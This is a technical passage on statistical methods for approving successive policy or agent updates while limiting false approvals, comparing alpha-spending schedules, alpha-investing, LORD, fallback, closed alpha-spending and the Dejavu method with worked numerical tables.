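If every test used the same level c > 0, however small, the budget δ would run out after δ/c tests. With δ = 0.05 and a level of one in a million, that happens after 50,000 tests. An endless series could use a constant level only if c = 0, and then no policy could ever be approved.

The same counting argument limits uneven schedules. At most δ/c tests can have a level of c or more, wherever they fall in the sequence. A budget of 0.05 allows at most five tests at 0.01 or fifty at 0.001, even if the operator saves them for the thousandth update or the millionth.

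If the levels never increase, α_k also cannot exceed δ/k, because the first k levels are each at least α_k and their sum is at most δ. The hundredth test can therefore get no more than it would under an equal split over 100 tests. No schedule can reach this ceiling at every k, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. For a maximum number of tests K declared in advance, Wu and colleagues use the levels δ/(k·H_K), where H_K is the sum of the first K terms of that series. For K = 100, H_K is 5.19 and the levels run from 0.0096 down to 0.000096. H_K keeps growing with K, so increasing K pushes every level towards zero.

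Bax and colleagues looked for a way around this limit for A/B tests by stopping a test only when a fixed share of all the looks so far have been significant, which allows a larger threshold at each look. They prove that a constant threshold is still impossible without a planned end, because it would again require a series that behaves like 1/k. Using k^(−q) with q just above 1 brings the thresholds as close to constant as desired, but makes the early ones stricter. The larger thresholds are not available for tests of separate candidates, because repeated significance is evidence about a single hypothesis.

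The decline also means that late tests need more data. With the earlier Hoeffding test, a gain of 0.1 and 90% power, the hundredth candidate needs about 5,160 pairs under the inverse-square schedule, compared with 3,650 under the equal split.

### Levels that depend on past results

Under Wu and colleagues' conditions, an operator can choose each level based on past results instead of following a fixed formula, as long as the level is fixed before the operator sees the new data and the levels never sum to more than δ. One simple way to do this is to keep a balance that starts at δ and spend a fraction of it on each test, varying the fraction as circumstances change. Suppose the operator spends 10% of the balance on an ordinary candidate and 30% on one that did unusually well on development data. If δ = 0.05 and only the second candidate looks promising, the first three levels are 0.005, 0.0135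 and 0.00315, and 0.02835 remains. Since no test can spend more than the balance, the total never exceeds δ.

Under the same conditions, an operator can change schedules midway. After nine tests under δ/(k(k+1)), a budget of 0.05 has 0.005 left. If the operator then learns that the project will end after 20 more tests, they can split the remainder equally, giving each test a level of 0.00025. Under the old schedule, the levels would have fallen from 0.00045 to 0.00006, and a third of the remainder would have gone unused.

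The lifetime budget limits the risk of approving an unsafe candidate only if the operator fixes each test's level before the data arrive. An operator might instead wait for the p-value, the smallest level at which the test would approve the candidate. If the p-value is no larger than the remaining balance, the operator approves the candidate and deducts the p-value. Otherwise the candidate fails and the operator deducts nothing. The deductions never total more than 0.05. But failures leave the balance unchanged, so each unsafe candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing until the first approval. The operator can therefore run the same risk as one who tests every candidate at 0.05 with no lifetime budget.

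The union bound requires only that the expected sum of the levels be at most δ, so the sum could exceed δ in some histories if it fell short in others. To use this freedom, the operator would need to know how likely each history is, which depends on how good future candidates turn out to be. Never letting the balance go below zero keeps the sum within δ in every history, which is stricter than the proof requires, but the operator can do it without knowing these probabilities.

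### What advances the test counter

All the formulas above depend on k, so the guarantee depends on whether the operator counts proposals, confirmations or approvals. A confirmation is a test that could install a new policy, unlike the informal screening that precedes it.

The operator can leave screened-out proposals uncounted as long as the confirmation uses data separate from the screen. A proposal that fails a screen on development data cannot replace the incumbent, so it cannot cause a false approval. Counting every proposal is also safe, but it makes later tests stricter than necessary. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, 39% of candidates with a gain of 0.1 pass the screen. If 39% of all proposals passed, the tenth confirmation would come at about the 26th proposal. Under δ/(k(k+1)), counting every proposal would lower the level of that confirmation from 0.00045 to 0.00007.

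Wu and colleagues count every confirmation the operator opens, including failures, because any of them could have approved an unsafe candidate. When a round has several candidates, each needs its own number unless the operator has a valid joint test for all of them. If an operator tests three candidates in every round, each at the level meant for one, the lifetime bound rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Retesting a rejected candidate on fresh data also takes a new number.

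Counting only approvals breaks the guarantee. Under δ/(k(k+1)), the counter would stay at 1 until a candidate passed, so every candidate until then would be tested at level 0.025. If the candidates are unsafe and independent and each passes with that probability, the risk of a false approval exceeds 50% after 28 tests and reaches 92% after 100. With an endless supply of such candidates, a false approval is certain. The operator's ledger would then show only 0.025 spent, because it omits all the failed tests run at the same level. Some rules raise or preserve levels after approvals, but they need their own accounting and cannot reuse a plain series.

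In principle, the counter could advance less often than once per confirmation. Only an unsafe candidate can cause a false approval, so, as Döhler and colleagues note, the ideal counter would advance only on unsafe candidates. The operator does not know which candidates are unsafe, so Tian and Ramdas estimate this from the p-values, advancing the counter only when a p-value exceeds some threshold λ, such as 0.5. An unsafe candidate's p-value exceeds λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so the counter misses on average at most a share λ of unsafe candidates. Multiplying every level by 1 − λ compensates for the misses.

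Suppose six of the first ten tests had p-values of 0.5 or less. The counter then stands at 5 for the eleventh test, and under δ/(k(k+1)) the level is half of 0.05/30, or 0.00083. The ordinary counter would give 0.00038. But if all ten p-values had been above 0.5, both counters would stand at 11 and the slower counter's level would be half the ordinary one. The method therefore suits a training procedure that produces many good candidates.

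Clearly bad candidates tend to have p-values close to 1, so they advance this counter even though they pose little danger. Tian and Ramdas's fuller method, ADDIS-Spending, also skips p-values above a second threshold. Its default settings cut the levels to a quarter, and it requires a further assumption about the distribution of unsafe candidates' p-values.

Tian and Ramdas prove their results for independent p-values, whereas plain spending is valid under any dependence. Döhler and colleagues observe that the simpler method, with only the threshold λ, needs a weaker condition than full independence, namely that each p-value is valid given the outcomes of earlier tests. A policy loop can meet this condition if it collects fresh data for every frozen candidate, even though each candidate depends on the earlier ones, but it generally cannot if it reuses test trajectories.

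### Dividing each level among several measurements

One approval may depend on several statistical claims. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) considers agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows. To pass, a candidate must beat the incumbent by a set margin on at least one primary objective. It must also stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected capability. With R such comparisons, each candidate needs R tests.

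Each of these tests has two sources of error. The scores come from an everyday evaluator, which may favour the candidate, for instance because the update changed the agent's writing style. Lonkar therefore draws a second, independent sample and scores it both with this evaluator and with a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of human judges. The test subtracts an upper bound on the evaluator's bias from a lower bound on the measured gain. Either bound can fail, so the scheme needs 2R error levels per candidate, each equal to

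3δ/(π²k²R)

The levels for candidate k add up to 6δ/(π²k²), the scaled inverse square. With δ = 0.05, one primary objective and four protected capabilities, each of the first candidate's ten levels is 0.0030, and each of the tenth candidate's ten levels is 0.000030.

Estimating the bias takes the most data because the discrepancy between two score differences can lie anywhere from −2 to 2. That is twice the range of a single score difference, so the same precision takes four times as many samples. Suppose a candidate exceeds its threshold by 0.1 and the operator divides that margin equally between the two sources of error. By Lonkar's planning formula, the first candidate then needs about 18,500 evaluation samples and 74,200 calibration samples for each comparison, and the tenth needs 79% more of each. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and they give each comparison a power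 above 99%.

Part of the required sample size comes from guaranteeing more than the absence of false approvals. Under Lonkar's theorem, all the bounds hold at once, including those for candidates that fail. To control false approvals alone, the operator need not divide the level among the protected capabilities, because a candidate that damages one of them can pass only if the test for that capability errs. With a single primary objective, every comparison could use the full 6δ/(π²k²), split only between evaluation and calibration. In the example, the levels for the first candidate would rise from 0.0030 to 0.0152, and the sample sizes from the planning formula would fall by 28%.

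Lonkar's counter also covers tests that do not install a policy. An operator may want to replace the reference version, and a series of small permitted losses could then accumulate unnoticed. Each replacement has to pass a "bridge test" against the previous reference, with its own tolerance and its own number from the same counter. If three candidates are tested before a bridge test, the bridge test uses the level for k = 4 and the next candidate uses the level for k = 5. The counter never resets, even after a rollback. If an agent may fall 0.02 below its current reference, and each of three replacements was allowed a loss of 0.01, the agent's total loss relative to the original reference is at most 0.05, provided all the bounds hold.

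Lonkar tested the scheme only on simulated scores, in 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, where every candidate had an even chance of being harmful. When the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25, a version without calibration accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, even though it used the same summable schedule. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate, so this version failed in nearly every campaign where it could have. The calibrated version accepted no harmful candidates. But with an unbiased evaluator and 5,000 samples of each kind, the calibrated version approved only 53% of the beneficial candidates, while the uncalibrated one approved them all. With 20,000 samples of each kind, both approved every beneficial candidate.

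## Earning budget back with approvals: alpha-investing

Under every schedule so far, the budget only shrinks. With the scaled inverse square and δ = 0.05, the 51st candidate gets a level of about 0.000012, whether the loop has installed fifty real improvements before it or none. Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a rule that treats these two loops differently. The budget becomes a balance, called wealth, which tests draw on and which grows whenever a test approves a candidate. A loop that keeps finding real improvements therefore need not run out of budget. Robertson and colleagues add that its levels need not tend towards zero as long as approvals continue.

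Earning budget back weakens the guarantee. Alpha-investing limits the proportion of approvals that are false, so a loop that approves more candidates may also make more mistakes. Here α is the limit on that proportion, which differs from a lifetime failure budget even when both are 0.05.

### A six-update ledger

The operator chooses α and a second constant η, usually 1 − α, and starts with wealth of at most αη. Before the j-th test, the operator sets a level α_j using the results of earlier tests. If the test refuses the candidate, the wealth falls by α_j/(1 − α_j). If it approves, there is no charge and the wealth grows by a reward ω of at most α. With R_j = 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the wealth after the j-th test is

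W(j) = W(j−1) − (1 − R_j) · α_j/(1 − α_j) + R_j · ω

The wealth may never fall below zero, so the operator can choose only a level whose charge the current wealth would cover.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.95, the initial wealth is 0.0475. Suppose the operator stakes half the current wealth on every test. A stake of s gives a level of s/(1 + s), so the first stake of 0.02375 gives a level of 0.0232. The table shows two loops over six updates, where each approval earns the full reward of 0.05. One loop approves two candidates at the start, and the other approves two at the end.

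| Test | Early approvals: level | Result | Wealth after | Early refusals: level | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | approved | 0.0975 | 0.0232 | refused | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0465 | approved | 0.1475 | 0.0117 | refused | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.0687 | refused | 0.0738 | 0.0059 | refused | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0356 | refused | 0.0369 | 0.0030 | refused | 0.0030 |
| 5 | 0.0181 | refused | 0.0184 | 0.0015 | approved | 0.0530 |
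| 6 | 0.0091 | refused | 0.0092 | 0.0258 | approved | 0.1030 |

The first loop's levels sum to 0.201, four times a lifetime failure budget of 0.05, and its third level alone exceeds 0.05. The second loop's levels sum to 0.071. At the fifth test, a candidate with a gain of 0.1 would need about 2,480 pairs of results in the first loop and 3,310 in the second to have a 90% chance of passing the Hoeffding test described earlier. By the end, however, the second loop has eleven times as much wealth as the first, which has lost wealth on four refusals since its last reward.

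Foster and Stine let the user choose the levels. One rule they suggested divides the current wealth by one plus the number of tests since the last approval, counting the test about to run. The first test after an approval then gets half the wealth, the next a third of what remains, and the next a quarter. During a run of refusals, the levels follow the series δ/(k(k+1)) almost exactly, with the wealth at the last approval in place of δ. After ten refusals from the start, the eleventh test would get a level of about 0.00036, compared with 0.000023 for an operator who stakes half the wealth each time.

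### What the guarantee limits

Let V(m) be the number of false approvals in the first m tests and R(m) the number of approvals of any kind. Alpha-investing guarantees, for every m,

E[V(m)] ≤ α · (E[R(m)] + η)

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), the expected number of false approvals divided by the expected number of approvals plus η. The rule keeps this ratio at or below α. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.95, a loop with 100 expected approvals can have up to 5.05 expected false ones. If it averaged that many and they occurred independently, the chance of making none would be below 1%.

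As before, each test must be valid given the results of earlier ones. The guarantee also explains the odd-looking charge. The proof in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) tracks a margin equal to α times the number of approvals so far, plus αη, minus the number of false approvals so far, minus the current wealth. The margin starts at zero because the initial wealth is αη.

With the full reward, ω = α, passing a candidate that deserves approval raises both the wealth and α times the number of approvals by α, so the margin doesn't change. If such a candidate fails, the wealth falls and the margin rises. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most α_j, which adds a false approval and lowers the margin by 1. It fails with probability at least 1 − α_j, which raises the margin by α_j/(1 − α_j). The expected loss is therefore at most α_j and the expected gain at least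 α_j, so the margin never falls on average and its expected value stays at or above zero. Since the wealth cannot be negative, the expected number of false approvals cannot exceed α(E[R(m)] + η).

Setting η to 1 − α makes this guarantee imply weak control of the familywise error rate, meaning that if every candidate is unsafe, the probability of at least one false approval is at most α. In that case every approval is false, so E[R] = E[V] and the guarantee becomes E[V] ≤ α(E[V] + 1 − α). Moving the E[V] terms to one side gives (1 − α)E[V] ≤ α(1 − α), or E[V] ≤ α. As in the union bound, the probability of at least one false approval is no greater than the expected number of false approvals, so it is also at most α.

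The argument fails as soon as some candidates are good, because their approvals add wealth that can be used to test the bad ones. Suppose the first 20 candidates are such large improvements that they all pass. The wealth is then 0.0475 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.0475. An operator who stakes half of it tests the next candidate at a level of 0.344, so an unsafe candidate would have up to a 34% chance of approval. The guarantee still holds comfortably, since it allows 1.06 expected false approvals for about 20.3 expected approvals.

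*Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "piggybacking" for spending budget earned on easy tests on doubtful ones. An investigator can order the tests to do this deliberately, but a lucky ordering has the same effect. In the paper's example of 200 null hypotheses, each of the first 100 had a 1% chance of being true and each of the last 100 had a 95% chance. One alpha-investing rule made eight false rejections among the last 100. A policy loop could easily follow this pattern unplanned if training finds the easy improvements first.

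Cook and colleagues fix this by setting the charge according to how likely the hypothesis is to be true, so that the investigator expects the same wealth from running the test as from skipping it. Their rule avoided the burst of errors in the example. To use it, an operator needs a believable estimate of the probability that the next candidate is unsafe, and the test is needed partly because no one has such an estimate.

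A second weakness is that the mFDR is a ratio of two averages, so it may not resemble the share of false approvals in any one loop. For example, a loop might have ten equally likely histories. In nine of them it makes 20 approvals, all correct, and in the tenth it makes a single approval, which is false. The expected number of false approvals is 0.1 and the expected number of approvals is 18.1, so with η = 0.95 the mFDR is about 0.5%. But the average share of false approvals, called the false discovery rate (FDR), is 10%, because the share is 100% in one history out of ten and zero in the rest. The FDR counts a loop with no approvals as having a share of zero.

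Foster and Stine concede that the mFDR is the weaker criterion. They partly make up for this by proving that their limit on it holds at every approval, as well as after any fixed number of tests. Robertson and colleagues report that the mFDR and FDR are very close in some simulations, but they still prefer the FDR where a method can guarantee it.

### Separating the charge from the level and the reward

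In Foster and Stine's rule, the level determines the charge, and the reward is a constant. Aharoni and Rosset let the operator choose all three. In their generalized alpha-investing, the operator pays a charge φ_j for every test, whatever the result, and receives a reward ψ_j if the test approves. The initial wealth is again αη. The reward must satisfy

ψ_j ≤ φ_j/ρ_j + α and ψ_j ≤ φ_j/α_j + α − 1

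where ρ_j is the best power, the highest probability of approval that any deserving candidate could have. The two limits correspond to the two halves of the proof above. The first keeps the margin from falling on average when the candidate deserves approval, and the second does so when it is unsafe.

For a charge of 0.01, with α = 0.05 and ρ_j = 1, the highest permitted level is 0.01/0.95, or 0.01053. At that level the second limit reduces the reward to zero, so the rule becomes plain spending. The levels can then sum to at most αη/(1 − α), which equals α when η = 1 − α, so this special case also keeps the familywise error rate at or below α. Foster and Stine's rule sets the level at 0.01/1.01, or 0.00990, and the reward at 0.06, so an approval adds a net 0.05, as before.

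Thus an operator who accepts a 6% lower level gets the entire reward. The more important sacrifice is the limit on the probability of any false approval.

Lowering the level further gains nothing if ρ_j = 1, because the first limit already caps the reward at 0.06. It helps when even the best possible candidate could fail the test. For example, if the best power is 0.5, a level of 0.00980 permits a reward of 0.07. Aharoni and Rosset prove that, for certain standard tests, the point where the two limits meet gives the largest expected reward for a given charge. The resulting rule, which they call expected-reward-optimal (ERO) investing, is the same as Foster and Stine's whenever ρ_j = 1. An operator who cannot bound how good a candidate might be should probably assume ρ_j = 1.

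They compared the rules on a stream of simulated tests in which one null hypothesis in ten was false. Each test used a single observation, so power was low. Each rule staked a tenth of its current wealth on each test and stopped when less than a thousandth of its initial wealth remained. The results below are averages over 10,000 runs with α = 0.05.

| Rule | Tests run | Correct rejections | False rejections | Estimated mFDR |
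|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spending | 66 | 0.559 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Alpha-investing | 81.5 | 0.868 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| ERO investing | 82.6 | 0.905 | 0.093 | 0.048 |

Alpha-investing made 55% more correct rejections than plain spending and twice as many false ones. Few of the extra correct rejections came from running more tests. When Aharoni and Rosset stopped every rule after exactly 200 tests, alpha-investing averaged 0.885 correct rejections and plain spending averaged 0.576. Alpha-investing did better because its rewards let it test at higher significance levels.

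### LORD: restarting the series

Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, proposed a rule that needs hardly any bookkeeping. The operator takes a schedule whose levels add up to α and uses the levels in order until a test approves a policy. The next test then goes back to the first level. They named the rule LORD, for "levels based on recent discovery".

The union bound explains why this works. Call the tests from one restart to the next approval a stretch. The levels available within a stretch sum to at most α, so the probability that the stretch ends in a false approval is at most α. After k approvals there have been k such stretches, and the average share of false approvals among them is therefore at most α as well. Plain spending gives the operator one budget for the lifetime of the system, whereas LORD in effect issues a new one after each approval.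 (The fallback rule also makes use of approvals, but it hands on only the level of the approved test and leaves the lifetime budget as it was.)

In this first version, rewards do not accumulate. Two approvals in a row leave the operator at the start of the series, just as one would. The later versions in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) separate the initial wealth w₀ from the reward b₀ and require that w₀ + b₀ ≤ α. In one of them, an approval starts a new series without ending the old ones, and each test's level is the sum of the current terms of all the running series.

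Robertson and colleagues describe an improved version, LORD++, in which the first approval earns α − w₀ and each later one earns the full α. The first reward is smaller because the first approval does not dilute an error in the FDR. If a loop has only one approval and it is false, the share of false approvals is 1/1. The denominator grows only from the second approval onwards.

The next table shows the levels when the first two candidates pass and the next four fail. All three columns use the series proportional to 1/(k(k+1)) with α = 0.05, and LORD++ starts with w₀ = 0.025.

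| Test | Plain series | LORD (2015) | LORD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 | 0.0117 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0039 |

LORD++ starts lower than the plain series because it reserves half of α for the first reward, but it is higher from the second test. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, plain spending had a power below 20% whatever proportion of the null hypotheses were false. LORD++ had substantially higher power unless that proportion was close to zero. Testing every hypothesis at 0.05 had higher power still, but when only 1% of the null hypotheses were false, an average of 65% of the rejections it produced were wrong.

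LORD++ keeps the mFDR at or below α if each unsafe candidate's test is valid given the earlier decisions, a condition that frozen candidates and fresh test data satisfy. The proof for the FDR also requires that the p-values of unsafe candidates be independent of one another and of all other p-values, and that the rule be monotone, meaning that extra past approvals never lower a later level. Independence is hard to claim when the result of one test decides which policy collects the training data for the next candidate, so it is safer to assume that a policy loop has only the mFDR guarantee.

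Javanmard and Montanari's third version of LORD sets levels from the wealth at the last approval and is not necessarily monotone, so their theorem does not apply to it. It still kept the FDR below 0.05 in their experiments.

A modified version of LORD allows arbitrary dependence between p-values, which can arise, for example, when tests share a control group. Its discount depends on the total number of tests run so far instead of the number since the last approval. If ξ_i is the fraction of the wealth at the last approval that the i-th test may use, the sum of ξ_i(1 + ln i) over all tests must not exceed α/b₀. An approval still adds wealth, but it no longer restarts the series. This removes much of LORD's appeal, since a late test gets only a small share of whatever the loop has earned.

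Even the FDR is an average, so the share of false approvals in a particular loop can be well above it, especially when there are few approvals. Javanmard and Montanari therefore also developed rules that limit the probability that this share exceeds a chosen value.

### Running out of wealth

Alpha-investing keeps a loop going only if candidates pass often enough. Let c be the wealth lost when a candidate is refused and r the probability that the next candidate passes. If an approval earns the full reward α, the expected change in wealth is rα − (1 − r)c, so wealth holds steady or grows on average when r is at least c/(c + α). For α = 0.05, this requires about 2% of candidates to pass at a test level of 0.001, 17% at 0.01, and more than half at 0.05.

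At Composer's fastest pace, about 1,750 tests a year, a loop would need about 294 approvals a year to keep every test's level at 0.01. The guarantee would then permit nearly 15 false approvals a year. About that many would occur if every good candidate passed, every other candidate was unsafe, and each unsafe one passed with probability 0.01, so an operator cannot count on the true number being far below the limit.

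Cook and colleagues state that wealth tends to grow if candidates usually deserve approval and the tests have high power, and tends to shrink if most candidates are unsafe or the tests are too small to detect good ones. Running out of wealth is called "alpha-death". It can happen to an operator who stakes a fixed amount each time. Always staking a fraction of the balance prevents it, but after ten refusals at half the balance, the test level has fallen from 0.0232 to 0.000023. A candidate with a gain of 0.1 then needs about 4,580 pairs for a 90% chance of passing, compared with 2,390 at the first test.

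A single approval would restore the wealth to more than its initial value. But the low level makes approval less likely unless the operator can collect more data, so a run of tests without an approval tends to continue. If each test has a fixed sample size, the loop may stop approving anything even after the training procedure has recovered.

Frequent approvals can also lead to an exhausted budget, because they raise the test levels and the charge for a refusal, α_j/(1 − α_j), grows without limit as the level approaches 1. At a level of 0.5, one refusal removes 1.0 from the budget, as much as twenty approvals add. Javanmard and Montanari found that the original alpha-investing rule lost power on streams with many real effects, and they attribute this to the charge. After enough approvals, the levels became so high that the rule could effectively stop. LORD avoids this problem by deducting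 only the level itself.

Operators can also keep testing by buying more data. Aharoni and Rosset describe a shared scientific database whose users contribute new samples in exchange for tests. In their example, one researcher needs 857 samples to run a test at level 0.05 with 90% power. A second researcher's test uses up 0.001, which leaves the first with a level of 0.049. Restoring 90% power at that level takes 863 samples, so the second researcher must supply the six extra. These contributions let the database serve an unlimited series of tests under plain alpha-spending, without rewards for rejections. Adding such rewards reduced the required contributions to almost nothing for users who used the system properly, but the database then limited the mFDR instead of the familywise error rate.

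### When the tests are themselves sequential

All of these rules assume that each candidate gets one test and one verdict. The test can be anytime-valid, like Dejavu's, but its level then stays fixed until the test ends, whatever happens elsewhere.

*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) removes that restriction. Its framework, SAVA, covers many comparisons running at once, each between two arms, A and B. At any decision time, the investigator can make a final selection of A or B, continue collecting data, or drop the comparison. The wealth earned by a selection is immediately available to all the other comparisons still running.

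For example, two candidates might be under test, each passing once its running score reaches 1/α_j, where α_j is its level. The first has a level of 0.01 and a score of 60, which is below its threshold of 100, so it must keep collecting data. If the second candidate passes and the reward raises the first one's level to 0.02, the threshold falls to 50 and the first candidate passes immediately on the data it already had. Changing the level mid-test like this is legitimate only because the test is anytime-valid.

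Yao and colleagues prove that SAVA controls the false selection rate at every decision time and report higher power than existing online methods on simulated and real data. They also present it as a solution to alpha-death. This may be partly because a verdict for either arm counts as a selection and earns wealth, so a run of clearly bad candidates need not exhaust it.

For the same reason, the false selection rate differs from the share of approvals that are false. It is the expected share of selections that name the worse arm. If arm A is the incumbent and arm B the candidate, correctly keeping the incumbent adds to the denominator. A loop that correctly kept the incumbent 95 times and falsely approved five candidates would have a false selection share of 5%, although every policy it installed was worse than the one it replaced. An operator who cares about what gets installed should use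 the ordinary setup with a designated null hypothesis, which Yao and colleagues treat separately, and count only approvals of candidates.

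## Passing an approved update's level to the next test

Alpha-investing can keep a successful loop supplied with budget, but it no longer limits the probability of making even one false approval. The online fallback rule described by Tian and Ramdas keeps this limit and still lets an approval raise the level of later tests. A correct approval is not an error, so the risk the operator allowed for that test remains available for the next one. Fallback only reuses the operator's initial δ, whereas alpha-investing adds new budget with each approval.

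### How a level survives an approval

The operator begins with a summable schedule, whose k-th term is a share s_k of the budget. Each test gets its own share, plus the whole level of the previous test if that test approved its candidate:

α_k = s_k + R_{k−1} · α_{k−1}

Here R_{k−1} is 1 after an approval and 0 after a refusal. With δ = 0.05 and s_k = δ/(k(k+1)), the first level is 0.025. If the first candidate passes, the second level is 0.0083 + 0.0250 = 0.0333, and if the second passes too, the third is 0.0375. If every earlier candidate passes, the n-th level is δn/(n+1), which approaches 0.05 but stays below it.

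These first three levels sum to 0.096, almost twice the budget, so adding up all the levels cannot prove the guarantee. The proof instead follows one small part of the budget, such as 0.001 of the first share. This part supports the first test, moves on to the second if a safe candidate passes, and continues this way until a refusal or a false approval. After a refusal, the part is gone. After a false approval, the count can stop, because the familywise error rate depends only on whether any error occurs. The part may have supported many tests by then, but at most one of them had an unsafe candidate. Each part therefore adds to the risk at most once, so the total risk is at most δ.

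The limit δ covers only the probability of at least one false approval. After a false approval, the operator, unaware of the mistake, passes on a level that should have been lost. If every candidate is unsafe and each is approved with a probability equal to its level, the expected number of false approvals is about 1.5% higher than δ. Plain spending also keeps that expected number at or below δ.

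Tian and Ramdas prove that fallback controls the familywise error rate under any dependence among the p-values, and that its levels are never lower than those of the plain schedule. Their result is for a given stream of hypotheses, so in a policy loop each test must also be valid conditional on the history before it, as under plain spending.

The gain in power can be very small. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, fallback had almost the same power as plain spending when the real effects were spread evenly over the sequence, and did noticeably better only when the effects clustered at the start. The next refusal uses up all the level passed on by earlier approvals, so isolated approvals add little power. If each candidate passes with probability r, each part of the budget supports an average of 1/(1 − r) tests, which is 1.25 when 20% of candidates pass, 2 when half do, and 10 when 90% do.

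The operator can also spread an approved update's level over several later tests, using weights that sum to 1. A single refusal then uses up less of that level, but the next test gets a smaller increase.

### Moving the counter only after a refusal

Closed alpha-spending, described in *The Online Closure Principle* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2023), reuses levels in another way. It uses a series of levels that never increase, and moves to the next one only when a candidate is refused. After an approval, the next test uses the same level again.

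The table compares the rules when δ = 0.05 and the series is δ/(k(k+1)). It also includes the original version of LORD, which restarts the series after every approval and limits the share of approvals that are false.

| Test | Result | Plain series | Fallback | Closed alpha-spending | LORD (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | pass | 0.0083 | 0.0333 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
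| 3 | fail | 0.0042 | 0.0375 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | fail | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 5 | pass | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | fail | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 |

Fallback gives the third test the highest level, but the level then falls by a factor of 15 after one refusal. Closed alpha-spending rises less during the run of approvals and falls less afterward, because the second and third terms of the series are still unused. Its levels match LORD's until the approval at test 5. LORD then returns to 0.0250, which requires new budget, while closed alpha-spending uses 0.0042 again.

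The guarantee holds because every unsafe candidate before the first false approval fails its test, which advances the counter. The first unsafe candidate therefore gets at most the first level in the series, the second at most the second level, and so on. These levels sum to at most δ. Safe candidates that fail also advance the counter, which only makes later levels smaller.

Fischer and colleagues derive the rule from a more general principle. To approve a candidate, the operator must reject, for every group that contains it, the hypothesis that all the candidates in the group are unsafe. When the length of the sequence is unknown, some of these groups include candidates that do not exist yet, so the operator can decide now only if a rejected group stays rejected whatever candidates join it later. Fischer and colleagues apply plain spending within each group, which meets this condition,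 and show that checking all the groups reduces to the simple counter. The proof uses the union bound and does not assume independent p-values. They also prove that every online method with a valid limit on the familywise error rate can be built from group tests of this kind.

### Dejavu's streams of tests

Tangri and Calliess adapted fallback to reinforcement-learning policies in Dejavu, which treats a policy as unsafe if its expected cost, such as the time a robot spends in hazardous areas, exceeds a set limit. Dejavu estimates this cost by importance sampling from the incumbent's trajectories. An inaccurate training simulator produces worse candidates, which fail the safety test more often or need more data, but does not weaken the guarantee.

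After a refusal, the incumbent stays, and Dejavu tests the next candidate on the trajectories it has collected. It collects more only if those are not enough for the candidate to pass. After an approval, the new incumbent produces different trajectories, so Dejavu starts again with no data. Tangri and Calliess call the tests against one incumbent a stream.

Reusing data means far less has to be collected, but it makes the tests in a stream depend on one another, because an unusually lucky batch of trajectories can favour several candidates. Dejavu therefore fixes all of a stream's levels before it collects the first trajectory. Suppose an operator with a budget of 0.02 for two candidates instead tested both on the same data, then gave the whole 0.02 to the one that looked better. Either candidate could then pass at 0.02, so the risk could be as high as 0.04. For the same reason, the training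 procedure may not use the stream's real-world data or test results to produce the next candidate.

Each stream gets one injection of new budget from the familiar series. Counting streams from zero, the k-th injection is

I_k = δ/((k+1)(k+2))

Dejavu divides this injection between the stream's first test and a reserve for retries. If φ is the fraction in reserve, the levels are

- first test: (1 − φ) · I_k, plus the level of the test that approved the current incumbent
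- p-th retry: φ · I_k/(p(p+1))

The retry levels sum to φ · I_k, however many retries there are. A larger reserve leaves more for later candidates if the first one fails, but more goes unused if the first one passes. That unused level is lost, because only the level of the test that approved the update carries over.

Dejavu sets φ to (f + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of tests before the stream began and f is the number of those that ended in refusal. This is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate of the probability of another refusal. It starts at one half, falls towards zero during a run of approvals, and settles near the refusal rate in a long mixed record.

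The table shows the levels with δ = 0.075, the budget in Tangri and Calliess's experiments.

| Test | Plain series | Simple fallback, every candidate passes | Dejavu, every candidate passes | Dejavu, every candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0271 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0563 | 0.0318 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.0600 | 0.0348 | 0.0016 |
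| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.0369 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 0.000029 | 0.0735 | 0.0469 | 0.000008 |

If every update is approved, Dejavu's n-th test adds δ/(n+1)² to the level, so the level approaches δ(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (π²/6 − 1)δ, or about 0.048. Under simple fallback, the level approaches the full 0.075. The difference is the total that Dejavu reserved for retries and never used.

The higher levels save data. Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the expected number of trajectories an approval needs, which is proportional to ln(1/α_k). Dejavu's bound is 21% higher than the plain series' bound at the first test, where half the injection is in reserve. If every candidate passes, Dejavu's bound is 32% lower at the third test and 71% lower at the fiftieth.

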